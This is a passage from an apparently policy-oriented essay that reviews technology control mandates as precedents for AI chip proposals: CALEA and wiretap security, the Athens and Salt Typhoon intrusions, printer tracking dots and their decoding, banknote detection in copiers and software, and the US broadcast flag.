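Congress defined "telecommunications carrier" in a way that allowed the FCC to extend the mandate beyond telephone companies. The term also covers a provider of transmission or switching if the FCC finds that its service replaces a substantial portion of local telephone service and that including it is in the public interest. In 2005, the FCC used this provision to include companies that supply broadband internet access over their own facilities and providers of internet telephony that connects with the ordinary telephone network.

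CALEA exempted information services, and the FCC itself had classified broadband as one under the Communications Act, the main US telecommunications statute, a classification that spared it the rules for telephone companies. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, and other groups challenged CALEA's extension to broadband in court, arguing that the FCC could not treat the same service as exempt under one statute and regulated under another. The FCC answered that CALEA had its own, broader definition of a carrier.

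In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FCC's extension of CALEA to broadband by two votes to one, in *American Council on Education v. FCC*. The majority accepted that a broadband service could include both transmission, which CALEA covers, and information services, which it exempts. The dissenting judge thought the exemption plainly applied to broadband.

Among controls that predate the AI chip proposals, CALEA is the main example of a mandate that widened after its adoption. The FCC and one court extended it to broadband carriers without a vote in Congress, which had last amended the act in 1996. They relied on a clause that Congress had included for this purpose and that covers only replacements for telephone service. The extension did not reach computers or telephones themselves, and it did not change the rule on encryption. If a user sends a message that only the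 recipient can decrypt, the carrier can deliver only the encrypted data to police. The spread of encryption has reduced what police can learn from a tap, although the law now covers more networks.

### The wiretaps in Athens

Opponents of CALEA argue that if a network contains a function for tapping any line, outsiders will eventually find a way to use it. The clearest example comes from Greece, where CALEA did not apply but Vodafone's switches had a similar function. From the summer of 2004 until March 2005, unknown intruders tapped the mobile phones of about 100 people on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister. The computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the operation in *The Athens Affair* (2007).

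Vodafone bought the switches from Ericsson, whose interception system had two parts: software inside the switch that copied calls, and a separate management program that a carrier's staff used to start and track taps. Vodafone had received the copying software in an upgrade but had not bought the management program. The intruders secretly modified the switches so that they could activate the copying software themselves. The switches then sent a second stream of each targeted call to one of a group of prepaid mobile phones.

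The operation was discovered by accident. In January 2005 the intruders seem to have updated their program, and the update stopped some text messages from being delivered. Ericsson investigated the resulting complaints and found the unauthorised code in March. Vodafone had it removed almost at once, which warned the intruders and deprived investigators of their best chance of tracing the prepaid telephones.

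The Athens case shows that the risk is real, but not that every interception system is equally exposed. The intruders needed deep knowledge of Ericsson's software and access to the switches, and people with both might have written their own program to copy calls. The built-in function saved them most of that work. However, Vodafone had the tapping function without the management program, which might have given its staff a list of authorised taps to compare with what the switches were doing. CALEA requires a carrier employee to activate each tap, which guards against police tapping calls without the carrier's involvement but offers little protection against software that can start a tap without the employee.

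### Salt Typhoon and the carriers' wiretap systems

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government says works for China. In September 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it had broken into American internet providers. In the final version of its November 2025 order, the FCC said the group had breached at least eight US communications companies in a campaign that affected dozens of countries.

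The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement on 13 November 2024 that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them involved in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement, which is the best official evidence that the intrusion reached material connected with wiretaps.

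Some accounts go further, such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025), which describes the attacks as giving the hackers access to federal wiretap and data requests under CALEA. But the joint statement did not specify which systems the hackers copied the information from, whether they could start their own taps, or whether they obtained private communications through the interception function or by some other means. An FCC fact sheet from the period refers only to "sensitive systems". The public record therefore does not establish that Salt Typhoon used the American wiretap function as the intruders in Athens used the Greek one.

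Even without control of the taps, a foreign intelligence service could use a list of surveillance targets to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching, and those agents could then change their behaviour or leave the country.

Defenders of the mandate blame the Salt Typhoon breaches on the carriers' poor security. According to the FCC, the hackers exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and needed no previously undisclosed ones. Software updates and better control of passwords might have kept them out. Even without CALEA, carriers would hold call records and court orders, since they had to assist with wiretaps before 1994. The hackers could have stolen both from a network with no built-in tapping function.

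This is a good reply to the claim that CALEA caused the intrusion, but it is less convincing as a defence of the mandate's safety. CALEA applies to many companies with different budgets and levels of skill, and the tapping function remains in their networks whether or not they keep their software up to date, so a mandate that is safe only in well-run networks will not be safe in all of them. The evidence so far suggests that bad security let the hackers in and that the duty to support wiretaps increased what they might gain, though it does not show by how much.

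The government's end of the system is also vulnerable. In March 2026, *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2026) reported a suspected breach of a network that the bureau uses to manage wiretaps and intelligence surveillance warrants. On 3 April the FBI confirmed a "major incident" (Thomas, 2026, *FBI Warns Congress*). The affected system held data from pen registers and trap-and-trace devices, along with personal information about people under investigation, but not the content of their calls. The hackers got in through an outside vendor. Several news outlets, citing officials, named China as the suspect, and CNN's reporters could not establish a connection with Salt Typhoon. The breach is little evidence about the safety of carriers' switches, because the FBI would have to store such records however it collected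 them. It does support the argument of Abelson and colleagues that stores of surveillance material attract attackers.

### The FCC's ruling and its reversal

On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC (2025) ruled that section 105 of CALEA "affirmatively requires" carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. Section 105 permits interception in a carrier's switching premises only with lawful authority and the intervention of an employee. The commission reasoned from the word "only" that carriers must prevent all other interception, including by hackers. In 2019 it had already interpreted the section as requiring carriers to avoid equipment whose suppliers might spy on their switches, as the National Law Review notes in its account of the new ruling.

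Under the ruling, a carrier was unlikely to meet its duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords, limiting each employee's access according to their job and requiring more than a password to log in. Failing to fix known flaws would also appear to breach the duty. Carriers had to apply these practices throughout the company, because a hacker who broke into an office computer might reach the surveillance systems through the network. The commission also proposed rules that would have required a wider group, including broadcasters, cable companies and satellite operators, to write and carry out plans for managing cybersecurity risks.

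Three trade associations, representing wireless, cable and broadband companies, asked the FCC in February to withdraw the ruling. In October they said that carriers had sped up software updates, tightened access controls and shared more information about threats since Salt Typhoon. On 20 November 2025 the commission, now under a Republican chairman, voted two to one to rescind the ruling and drop the proposed rules. The associations welcomed the decision in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), which calls the January measures "prescriptive and counterproductive".

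The commission's October draft sets out the legal case for reversal in detail. Its main points were that:

- the FCC can enforce CALEA only through rules that it has adopted, while enforcement of the statute itself belongs to the courts;
- section 105 covers interception "within its switching premises", and so does not extend to every part of a carrier's network;
- in federal wiretap law, "interception" means acquiring a communication while it is in transit, whereas many of the January measures also protect stored data.

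The FCC draft also called the ruling ineffective because it imposed the same vague standard on every carrier and gave no guidance on which weaknesses to fix first.

Anna Gomez was the sole dissenter. In her *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), she argued that the wording of section 105 does place a cybersecurity duty on carriers and that voluntary cooperation had already failed to stop Salt Typhoon. She proposed that, if the problem was a lack of public comment or clarity, the FCC improve the requirements through its normal rulemaking process, but her colleagues declined.

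The wording of section 105 supports each side in part. A hacker who switched on a tap inside a carrier's switch, as the intruders did in Athens, would be making the kind of interception that the section forbids without lawful authority, so it is hard to see how a carrier could comply while leaving its tapping function unprotected. Theft of call records from a billing computer fits the section much less well, because the computer may be outside the switching premises. The January ruling applied a provision about the control of wiretaps to the security of whole companies, and much of what Salt Typhoon did is in the area that the provision covers least clearly.

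By late 2026 the FCC had returned to binding security requirements, but under a different law. On 29 October it approved rules for companies authorised under section 214 of the Communications Act to provide international telecommunications services. *Unpacking The FCC’s International Section 214 Overhaul* (2026), a summary for affected companies, says these carriers must follow baseline cybersecurity practices within a year of the rules taking effect and certify that they do. The rules apply to carriers because they hold international authorisations, not because they have a wiretap function. CALEA still requires carriers to be able to tap their customers, but the FCC no longer interprets it as imposing a general duty to keep hackers out.

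## Printer identification dots and the view that a few suppliers are enough

Identification dots are the best evidence for the supplier view because they spread through the world's colour laser printers without a statute, whereas it took one to put wiretap functions into every American telephone network. A colour printer already contains yellow toner and stores its own serial number, so marking a page takes little more than extra software. Because only a few companies build these printers, an understanding with them also covers buyers in countries whose governments never asked for the dots.

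The companies had little reason to resist, since marks that customers could not see did not reduce sales. Xerox devised its code to calm fears that people would use its colour copiers to counterfeit banknotes, so the marks helped it sell copiers as well as helping the police.

### How a printer marks a page

The dots are about 0.006 inches (0.15 millimetres) across, according to van Beusekom, Schreyer and Breuel in *Automatic Counterfeit Protection System Code Classification*. The patent *Method and apparatus for detecting photocopier tracking signatures* explains that the toner is yellow because most people see yellow less well than other colours. Yellow absorbs blue light, so the dots look black against the paper under a blue lamp. Viewing only the blue channel of a good scan has the same effect.

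The printer repeats the pattern over the whole page, so a reader can usually find an intact copy even if text or pictures cover others. The pattern's shape and placement vary. In a letter to the Secret Service, EFF (2005) described Xerox patterns that filled a half-inch by one-inch rectangle, and Canon patterns with an irregular outline. Van Beusekom and his co-authors found that some printers seem to put dots only around the printed areas and leave large blank spaces unmarked.

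### The Xerox DocuColor code

EFF's researchers broke the Xerox code by printing the same page repeatedly on one machine and comparing the results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*. The right-hand part of the pattern stayed the same, as a serial number would, while other parts changed in small steps, as a clock would.

EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows. The top row and the leftmost column serve only to catch reading errors. Each of the other 14 columns has seven positions, worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 from top to bottom, and a reader adds up the values of the positions that contain dots. In the source code of EFF's *DocuColor pattern interpretation* (2005), a program that decodes a grid, column 2 from the left holds the minute, column 5 the hour, column 6 the day, column 7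 the month and column 8 the last two digits of the year. Columns 14 to 11 hold the serial number, two digits to a column, starting with column 14. The program prints the value of column 15 without interpreting it and ignores columns 3, 4, 9 and 10.

Suppose that a printer with the serial number 00052718 produced a page at 16:42 on 23 June 2005, and that the columns with no known meaning are empty. The grid would contain these values:

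| Column | Meaning | Positions with a dot | Value | Extra dot in top row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Serial number, digits 1–2 | none | 00 | yes |
| 13 | Serial number, digits 3–4 | 4, 1 | 05 | yes |
| 12 | Serial number, digits 5–6 | 16, 8, 2, 1 | 27 | yes |
| 11 | Serial number, digits 7–8 | 16, 2 | 18 | yes |
| 8 | Year | 4, 1 | 05 | yes |
| 7 | Month | 4, 2 | 06 | yes |
| 6 | Day | 16, 4, 2, 1 | 23 | yes |
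| 5 | Hour | 16 | 16 | no |
| 2 | Minute | 32, 8, 2 | 42 | no |

The extra dots give every column an odd number of dots, a method of error detection called parity. The day, 23, needs four dots, so the printer adds a fifth at the top of column 6. The leftmost column does the same for the rows. In the row worth 4, columns 6, 7, 8 and 13 contain dots, so the printer adds a fifth in column 1.

Suppose someone reading the page misses the dot worth 4 in column 6, so the day appears to be 19. Column 6 now has four dots, an even number, and the row worth 4 also has an even number. The column and the row cross at only one position, so the reader knows which dot is missing and can restore the date. If the reader makes two mistakes, some counts will still be even, but they will no longer identify the wrong positions. EFF's program then warns that it cannot correct the errors, and the reader can turn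 to another copy of the grid on the same page.

### From a page to a buyer

The DocuColor code identifies a machine and a time but does not contain anyone's name. According to van Beusekom and colleagues, a licensed laboratory extracts a code from the document and sends it to the manufacturer, which looks up the printer's owner in its records. According to press reports cited in EFF's letter, such records come from the distributor, which notes the purchaser's identity at the time of sale.

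The method therefore finds the buyer at best. If the buyer is a copy shop or a large office, hundreds of people may have used the machine, and a privately resold printer may lead to the wrong person. The dots can still be useful without the manufacturer's help. Seth Schoen, EFF's staff technologist, told Tom's Hardware that he could tell whether two pages came from the same printer and which was printed first. An investigator could use this to group anonymous leaflets or to compare them with a test page from a suspect's printer.

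### What governments asked for

The public learned of the marks about twenty years after Xerox introduced them. In October 2004 *PC World* reported that Dutch railway police were using them to investigate a large ticket-forging operation. A month later it reported that several companies were quietly encoding serial numbers on every page and that governments, including the US government, used the marks to track counterfeiters. In July 2005, while still working on the DocuColor code, EFF asked the Secret Service for its records on the marks.

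The Secret Service admitted to a deal, and Xerox acknowledged the role of governments in a German product sheet that EFF quoted in its letter. EFF translated the passage as saying that the DocuColor 5252 "complies with the standards of numerous governments", but the German word *Forderung* is closer to "demand". The difference matters because a standard might be a published rule, while a demand can be private. Xerox did not name the governments or cite a law.

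EFF eventually sent requests to ten federal agencies, and the Treasury's Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints US banknotes, released material to EFF in December 2008. In 2012 the Secret Service answered another request with a list of cooperating companies. Slashdot's *FOIA Request Shows Which Printer Companies Cooperated With US Government* lists them as Canon, Brother, Casio, HP, Konica, Minolta, Mita, Ricoh, Sharp and Xerox. That account is second-hand, and it concerns companies that help the government identify counterfeiters. A company could do so by answering questions about a serial number without having promised to install a code. The list makes a general agreement among manufacturers more likely but does not prove that one existed.

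No statute seems to require printer identification dots. *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* (2014), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes an analysis that found no law or regulation requiring the marks, and none preventing manufacturers from dropping them or letting customers opt out. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, through which central banks cooperate against counterfeiting, has denied developing the marks.

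### How widely the marks spread

The largest published survey, from Dresden University of Technology, is *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018). It covered 1,286 pages from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers, and some of the pages came from the German research centre's earlier collection. The security company Sophos reported that the researchers found four pattern formats. The university's announcement, *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018), adds that some patterns were previously unknown. On the GitHub page for their software, the researchers state that almost every commercial colour laser printer leaves such marks.

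The earlier German study sorted patterns by the distance between one repetition and the next, following the forensic examiner Janis Tweedy, who had defined 13 classes. Its software measured the vertical distance correctly on 61 of 67 test pages, and both the vertical and horizontal distances on 57. The 13 classes do not contradict the four formats, because printers that encode information in the same way can space the repetitions differently.

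The researchers found four formats among 18 manufacturers, which suggests that many companies shared a design. They may have agreed on it, or some may have bought their printing mechanisms from others. Either explanation is consistent with the view that a few suppliers are enough, since a control spreads more easily when each company doesn't have to invent its own. But the researchers did not draw a random sample of printers on sale in 2018, and pages from an older collection provide little information about new models. The survey is good evidence that the practice was widespread among manufacturers, but weaker evidence of how much of the current market it covers.

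### Secrecy and the absence of a choice

Secrecy made it easier for manufacturers to adopt the marks. For about twenty years, customers did not know about them and so could not object, and no company had to explain why its printers recorded the time and the serial number on private letters. According to the analysis on Schneier's blog, some manufacturers mentioned the marks in their documentation, but none explained exactly how they worked.

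The practice continued after it was disclosed. By 2018 the code had been public for thirteen years, and newspapers had connected it with a famous leak. Secrecy may therefore have been needed to introduce the dots but not to keep them in use. This weakens the security view's explanation that buyers tolerated the marks only because they did not know about them.

The survival of the dots does not prove that buyers approved of them either, because colour laser printers without a code were hard to find. EFF offered to publish a statement from any manufacturer that declared its printers left no tracking information, yet EFF continued to warn about every recent model. Buyers could use a black-and-white printer instead, but that is a poor substitute for anyone who needs colour.

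The case has other limits as evidence for the supplier view. The dots never block printing, so innocent users have no false positives to complain about. No legislature voted on them, so supporters never had to defend the costs in public and opponents had no bill to defeat. The stated purpose was narrow, but the printer marks every colour page, whether or not it resembles a banknote. The history of the dots is thus a poor guide to how people would react to a printer or computer that stopped working when it detected suspected wrongdoing.

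### The Reality Winner case

The dots became widely known in June 2017 because of Reality Winner, a contractor at a government facility in Georgia. On 5 June The Intercept (2017), an online news outlet, published scanned images of a top-secret NSA document from an anonymous source. The Justice Department announced Winner's arrest shortly afterwards. In a blog post, Robert Graham of the security firm Errata Security (2017) showed readers how to find yellow dots on the images and enter them into EFF's decoding tool. The decoded dots gave a printing time of 6:20 on 9 May 2017 and, according to Fortune (2017), a printer with model number 54 and serial number 29535218. The 54 probably came from column 15, whose meaning EFF had not established.

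Graham argued that the NSA, which logs its print jobs, could match these details to the person who printed the document. That was possible, but the FBI agent who applied for the arrest warrant described a different route. Garrick (2017), in *Criminal Complaint*, gave this sequence:

1. On 30 May the news outlet contacted the agency about a forthcoming story and supplied a copy of the document.
2. The agency noticed that the pages appeared folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand.
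3. An internal audit showed that six people had printed the report.
4. A check of those six people's desk computers found that only Winner had been in e-mail contact with the outlet.
5. On 3 June Winner admitted to Garrick that she had printed the report, removed it and posted it.

Garrick did not mention the dots, but he stated that he had not included everything he knew, so the agency may have read them on the copy it received. The dots that Graham decoded cannot have led to the arrest, because Winner confessed two days before The Intercept published the images. The Intercept said it did not know who its source was, and warned that the government's documents contained unproven assertions. Winner later accepted a plea agreement, and Sophos reported in 2018 that she was set to serve at least five years under it.

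The case shows that the code works. The date in the dots matches the date on which, according to Garrick, Winner printed the report, and a program from 2005 could still read a page from 2017. The case is poor evidence that investigators needed the dots, since the agency had its own record of who printed what. The dots would matter more for a page from a home printer or a small office without such a log, but tracing it would depend on the manufacturer's sales records.

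The Dutch railway investigation is a better example of police relying on the marks, since officers worked with the manufacturer to trace the buyer. The press account that EFF summarised describes the method but does not report a conviction. Fear of identification may also have deterred counterfeiters from using colour laser printers, and a count of successful traces would miss that effect. No published figures show how large it was.

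### Anonymous speech and wider uses

EFF's concern for dissident writers is part of a wider objection that the marks undermine the right to speak anonymously. Dr. Dobb's reported that Seeing Yellow, a campaign started by a group at the MIT Media Lab, described the practice as a "direct attack on the privacy of the owners and users of printers". Satu Hassi, a member of the European Parliament, raised the matter with the European Commission in a parliamentary question in November 2007.

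The official reply in the United States was that honest users had nothing to fear. Lorelei Pagano, a counterfeiting specialist at the Secret Service, told *PC World* in 2004 that the agency obtained information from the marks "purely in [the case of] a criminal act". Her words also cover crimes such as forging a railway ticket or leaking a classified document, although the magazine took her to mean only counterfeiting cases. Her assurance described only the Secret Service's conduct, not that of other agencies.

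The Dutch investigation shows that police were using the marks for more than banknote cases before the public knew the marks existed. Van Beusekom and his co-authors suggested that a company that processes many invoices could check whether a regular supplier's invoices suddenly came from a different class of printer, which might indicate a forgery. The marks could also be used to trace leaks, although the Winner case does not establish that any government has done so.

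Access to the codes has also widened. When the German researchers wrote, only licensed laboratories and manufacturers had the full decoding methods. Regula, a maker of forensic equipment, now advertises software that detects the dots automatically. Richter and his co-authors publicly released a tool that reads the dots and can also hide a printer's code by adding more yellow dots to the page. They wanted to help whistleblowers, but forgers can use the same function. As with Clipper, a determined user can evade the control, but most people who print in colour will never know about it.

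## Banknote detection in copiers, scanners and image editors

Many colour copiers will not copy a banknote, and since about 2002 many home printers, scanner programs and image editors have blocked banknotes too. Banknote detection supports the supplier view more strongly than the printer dots do, because users can see the block and manufacturers have kept it anyway. Colour copiers detect a pattern of small rings, while products for home computers use a separate detector for a different feature, which the central banks keep secret.

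### The rings that stop a copier

Banknotes contain fine patterns that low-resolution copiers visibly distort, but modern machines copy too precisely to distort them. Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, writes in *Software detection of banknote images* (2006) that colour copiers then gained a function that stops them from printing when they detect a pattern of small circles, which many countries had added to their notes.

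Murdoch's Cambridge colleague Markus Kuhn identified the pattern in February 2002 and named it the EURion constellation, after the euro and the constellation Orion. It consists of five circles, each about a millimetre across, usually yellow but often green or orange (Kuhn 2002, *The EURion Constellation*). On the American $20 note of the time, the circles are the zeros of small yellow "20"s scattered across the background.

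Kuhn also outlined how a copier could find the pattern:

1. It scans the page and examines the blue channel, in which the circles stand out as printer dots do.
2. It applies a matched filter, which compares a small template of one circle with every position in the image and gives a high score wherever the two agree.
3. It checks whether five of the high-scoring points have the right arrangement. Five points have ten distances between them, and turning the note on the glass changes none of them, so a comparison of distances would work at any angle.

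The test checks only for the mark. A contributor to the 2004 mailing-list discussion *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers* reported that five circles on an otherwise blank sheet were enough to make one copier react as it would to a banknote. Murdoch found that the copier he knew of also needed the circles and would copy a note without them. The mailing-list contributor had heard that the Japanese company Omron invented the pattern, but called this hearsay.

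### A different detector for home computers

In May 2000 the governors of the G10 central banks authorised work on a system to stop people from counterfeiting money with personal computers. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), then made up of 27 central banks and note-printing authorities, developed the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS). The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the group's secretariat, announced the system in March 2004 in *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting*.

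In January 2004 Richard Smith examined software on his own computer and found the address of the central banks' website, rulesforuse.org, inside the driver, the program that controlled his HP photo printer. He concluded that HP had shipped currency detection since at least the summer of 2002, and he listed six affected models. Users had reported that such printers printed about an inch of a banknote, then stopped and printed the web address. *HP printers and currency anti-copying measures* (Harkless, 2004) relays an Associated Press report that the detection system covered about 90% of printer drivers and would soon be in scanners' internal software.

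Photoshop CS, a version of Adobe's image editor released in October 2003, drew more attention. It would not open detailed images of banknotes. People assumed it detected Kuhn's rings. EDRi's *EU prepares ban on banknote forgery software* (2004) made this assumption, and the 2019 survey of document security also connects the rings with desktop publishing programs. Murdoch tested the assumption by altering images of banknotes and recording which ones the software would not open.

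Murdoch (2004), in *Software Detection of Currency*, gives two results against the idea that the software detects banknotes by their rings. The software opened an image cut from a £10 note that contained every known instance of the rings. When he included one more column of pixels, it refused the image, and it still refused after he blanked out the rings. Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro, a rival editor, both refused an image from the new $20 note that contained no complete ring pattern, but opened it once he cropped away its black border. The rings were therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for detection, and Murdoch thought they probably played no part.

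He also tested whether the software judged an image by its histogram, the number of pixels of each shade. He repeated the $20 image as tiles, which kept the same histogram, and the editors opened the result, so detection depends on the arrangement of the image and not only on its mixture of colours. The software could recognise small pieces of a note. From a scan of a £20 note measuring 3,524 by 1,906 pixels, it blocked a square of about 320 pixels a side, or 1.5% of the area.

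Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro gave the same results on borderline images, so Murdoch inferred that they contained the same code. In that code he found the letters DMRC, the stock-market symbol of Digimarc, a watermarking company, and news reports later confirmed that Digimarc had developed the detector for the central banks. Currency News, a trade publication, describes Digimarc's digital watermark as central to the system. The watermark is a set of slight variations in the printed artwork that people overlook but a program can detect. Watermark detection would explain why the rings made no difference, although Murdoch's tests alone do not show what the code was measuring.

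### Who supplied the detector, and on what terms

The central banks gave the code to manufacturers for free. According to GCN (2004), an American publication for government technology staff, the Federal Reserve asked the industry for help, but a spokeswoman declined to say how many companies had accepted, citing confidentiality agreements. Adobe said the group had asked it not to publicise the feature. Companies received a finished module without its source code or an explanation of how it worked, so they did not know exactly what their own products would block.

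*Basic statement about companies deploying CDS*, a confidential draft of questions and answers for US officials that EFF later published, describes all the world's major inkjet printer manufacturers as working voluntarily with the Federal Reserve and the Treasury. According to the draft, millions of devices already contained the system, and the central banks expected tens of millions to contain it by the end of 2003. The published copy is dated 2008, but that forecast means the text was evidently written earlier. Experts had chosen the technology because it was easy to add to notes, suited the notes of many countries and could spread widely in the computer industry. The draft told officials not to name the companies.

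Adobe and Jasc, the maker of Paint Shop Pro, both said publicly that including the code was optional. Adobe's account of the negotiations is the best evidence that this was true in practice. It said that the central banks had proposed versions before the one in Photoshop CS, and that these had failed because they produced too many false positives. A company legally required to include the code would have been less able to hold out for a better version. Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* still says that the company included the code at the group's request.

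Some European officials wanted to make the system mandatory. In 2004 Gerhard Schmid, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission whether it intended to make the system a mandatory security standard (the Dutch version of his question is titled *Veiligheidsnormen voor beeldbewerking bij scans van bankbiljetten*). In June the British newspaper *The Observer* reported that the requirement would go into draft EU legislation before the end of the year. That August, in *Euro banknotes* (2004), the European Central Bank (ECB) announced a public consultation and confirmed that it wanted an EU-wide law requiring manufacturers and importers of computer hardware and software to include the group's modules.

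In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, written after its membership had grown to 35, the CBCDG still described adoption as voluntary and said that a number of countries were considering legislation, purchasing preferences and import restrictions. The possibility of a law may have encouraged companies to cooperate, but the major inkjet manufacturers had agreed before the ECB's consultation. There were few of them, the module cost them nothing, and no company put itself at a disadvantage by accepting it, because its competitors had accepted it too.

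The system has also lasted. According to Currency News, Digimarc and the central banks have extended their agreement to the end of 2029, more than 25 years after the first HP drivers with the function. The central banks would have little reason to keep paying for a detector that manufacturers had abandoned, though the renewal does not show how many new products contain it.

### The objections of 2004

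Critics complained first about the secrecy. Smith asked whether a future version might report offenders to the central banks, since a link to rulesforuse.org could easily carry the name of the image file or the user's email address. The central banks replied that the system could not track the use of a computer, and the CBCDG later added that independent testing had confirmed this. Users could not check the claim because the code was closed even to the companies that distributed it. Neither Smith nor Murdoch reported finding any tracking.

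The second complaint was that artists, advertisers and teachers may have good reasons to reproduce money. Eric Stevens, in the discussion that Harkless continued, argued that the new version of Photoshop did little to help counterfeiters, who could use an older one, so the restriction would mainly obstruct legitimate customers. The central banks responded by offering approved images for reproduction, and the American draft directed users to a government website for them. These images are more useful to a designer who needs a picture of a standard note than to one who needs to scan a particular note. Relying on them also gives the issuer control over the supply. Adobe acknowledges that some countries permit reproduction for specific purposes while others treat any copy as a crime, but the software blocks copying for every purpose because it cannot detect why a user is doing it.

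Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, raised a harder problem for the proposed EU law. The usual example was GIMP, a free image editor. McCullagh (2004), an American journalist who ran a mailing list on technology and politics, pointed out that the proposal assumed that users could not modify their programs and that the supplier was subject to European law. Neither is generally true of open-source software. Horns (2004) asked whether the authorities would ban GIMP because anyone could remove the call to the detector, and whether GIMP's developers would even receive the detector's code. Publishing that code would have shown counterfeiters how the detector worked, so it was hard to include a secret detector in an open-source program.

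Harkless replied that an open-source editor would no longer be enough once printer drivers and scanners also refused banknotes. A counterfeiter would then need an unprotected scanner, editor and printer, so a company that left the detector out of one program would not defeat the whole system. Even so, Murdoch thought someone could probably alter Photoshop to skip the check without understanding how the check worked.

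There were few complaints about false positives, which might have caused the most trouble. Murdoch judged that the designers had chosen to miss some banknotes rather than block innocent images, and he failed to produce a false positive. He noticed that ordinary pictures opened quickly while his altered banknotes took a few extra seconds. He suggested that the program began with a fast test and used slower, more accurate ones only in doubtful cases. If so, the detector would cause almost no delay for nearly all users.

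### Whether it reduced counterfeiting

The figures for euro notes look promising at first. After rising strongly from January 2002, when the notes entered circulation, the number of counterfeits the ECB recovered was about 311,000 in the second half of 2003 and 307,000 in the first half of 2004. The ECB's *The euro banknotes* (2005) reports that the number had levelled off at just under 50,000 a month since October 2003, the month Adobe released Photoshop CS.

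This is weak evidence that the detector worked. Counterfeits of a new currency start at zero, so their number would rise and then level off in any case. HP had been shipping its detector since 2002, while the number was still climbing. The ECB (2005) counted about 594,000 counterfeits in all of 2004, 8% more than in 2003. It said that security features, public education and police work protected the notes, and its examples of police success were raids on illegal print shops in Spain, Italy and Lithuania. A detector in home software might not have affected those shops.

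The totals also do not separate notes made on home equipment from those made on printing presses. A useful comparison would track the number of home-made counterfeits before and after the detector spread, for notes with and without the watermark. Neither the central banks' 2004 announcement nor the CBCDG's questions and answers gives an estimate of how many counterfeits the system prevented.

Banknote detection could plausibly deter casual offenders. Stevens, a critic, conceded that the software might stop teenagers from printing $5 notes to fool an arcade change machine, but thought this gain too small to justify the burden on everyone else. The central banks thought small offences mattered, because nobody reimburses a shopkeeper who accepts a false note. Both positions assume that detection has some effect on amateurs, which cannot be confirmed or ruled out from the published totals.

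### 3D printers and gun parts

The closest current attempt to copy this arrangement involves 3D printers. In 2026 lawmakers in California, New York and Washington State considered measures that would require 3D printers to recognise designs for guns or gun parts and refuse to print them. Amendments can change both the requirement and its start date, so each legislature's records are the best guide to the current status of its measure. The proposals are too recent to have produced results, but the banknote case shows which part of the task would be difficult.

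Banknote detection works because banknotes are easy for machines to recognise. A central bank designs every genuine note, so it can put a mark in the artwork and give manufacturers a detector for it. The number of designs is also small. Counterfeiters can alter the image only so far to escape detection, because a false note that looks wrong is hard to spend.

Gun parts have none of these advantages. No single issuer designs them, and the people who share the files have no reason to add a mark that would block their own work. A part has to work but does not have to look like any particular original, so a designer can change its outward shape without affecting its function. Many parts also resemble harmless objects when printed separately. A tube, a bracket or a spring housing might belong to a gun or a vacuum cleaner, and a toy or film prop may look more like a gun than a real component does.

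The printer would also have difficulty recognising a part, because it usually receives only instructions for moving the print head, layer by layer. A separate program on a computer converts the design into these instructions. Either the printer would have to reconstruct the object from the movements, or the state would have to regulate the conversion program as well. Some of these programs are open source, which raises the same question that Horns asked about GIMP.

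When offences are rare, most of what a detector blocks may be harmless. Suppose one print in 100,000 is a gun part, and a detector catches every gun part but wrongly refuses one harmless print in 1,000. Among 100,000 prints, it would stop one gun part and about 100 harmless objects. The banknote detector avoided this problem by searching for a mark that ordinary pictures do not contain. A 3D printer could come closer to that by refusing only exact copies of known gun files, but a small change to a file would get past the check.

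## The US broadcast flag and the view that law and politics decide

The central banks got their detector into printers and image editors without a law, but the FCC adopted a binding rule for the broadcast flag, a control on copying digital television. The rule required manufacturers to build the control, from 1 July 2005, into every new device that could receive digital broadcasts, and some television makers expected to be ready a year early. On 6 May 2005, eight weeks before the deadline, a federal court struck the rule down because Congress had never given the FCC power over what a receiver does with a programme after receiving it. This is the best single case for the view that law and politics decide, since neither engineers nor buyers had a chance to decide the outcome.

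### How the flag worked

American stations broadcast digital television without encryption, so anyone with a receiver could make a copy as good as the original and put it on the internet. The flag was a short string of bits that a station could add to the data accompanying a programme. It did not scramble the picture, so a receiver could ignore it, and the scheme would work only if the law required new receivers to respond to it.

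According to the FCC's *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003), more than 80 representatives of the film, broadcasting, cable, electronics and computer industries discussed the scheme between November 2001 and June 2002. They agreed on the marker but not on everything devices should do to respond to it. EFF wrote in its *FNPRM Comments* that it had attended all the meetings and submitted a minority opinion.

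The rule applied to any product with a demodulator, the component that turns a digital television signal into a stream of data. This included television sets, video recorders and personal computers with tuner cards, but not computers that could not receive broadcasts. Receivers made before the deadline would keep working without restriction. Companies that sold demodulators as separate parts had to get a written promise from each buyer to use them only in compliant products or resell them only to buyers who had made the same promise.

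A compliant receiver had to look for the flag, and if it found one, it could send the programme out only in certain ways. The main ones in the FCC's rules were:

- through an analogue output, without restriction;
- as a television signal that still carried the flag;
- through a digital output with a protection technology that the FCC had approved;
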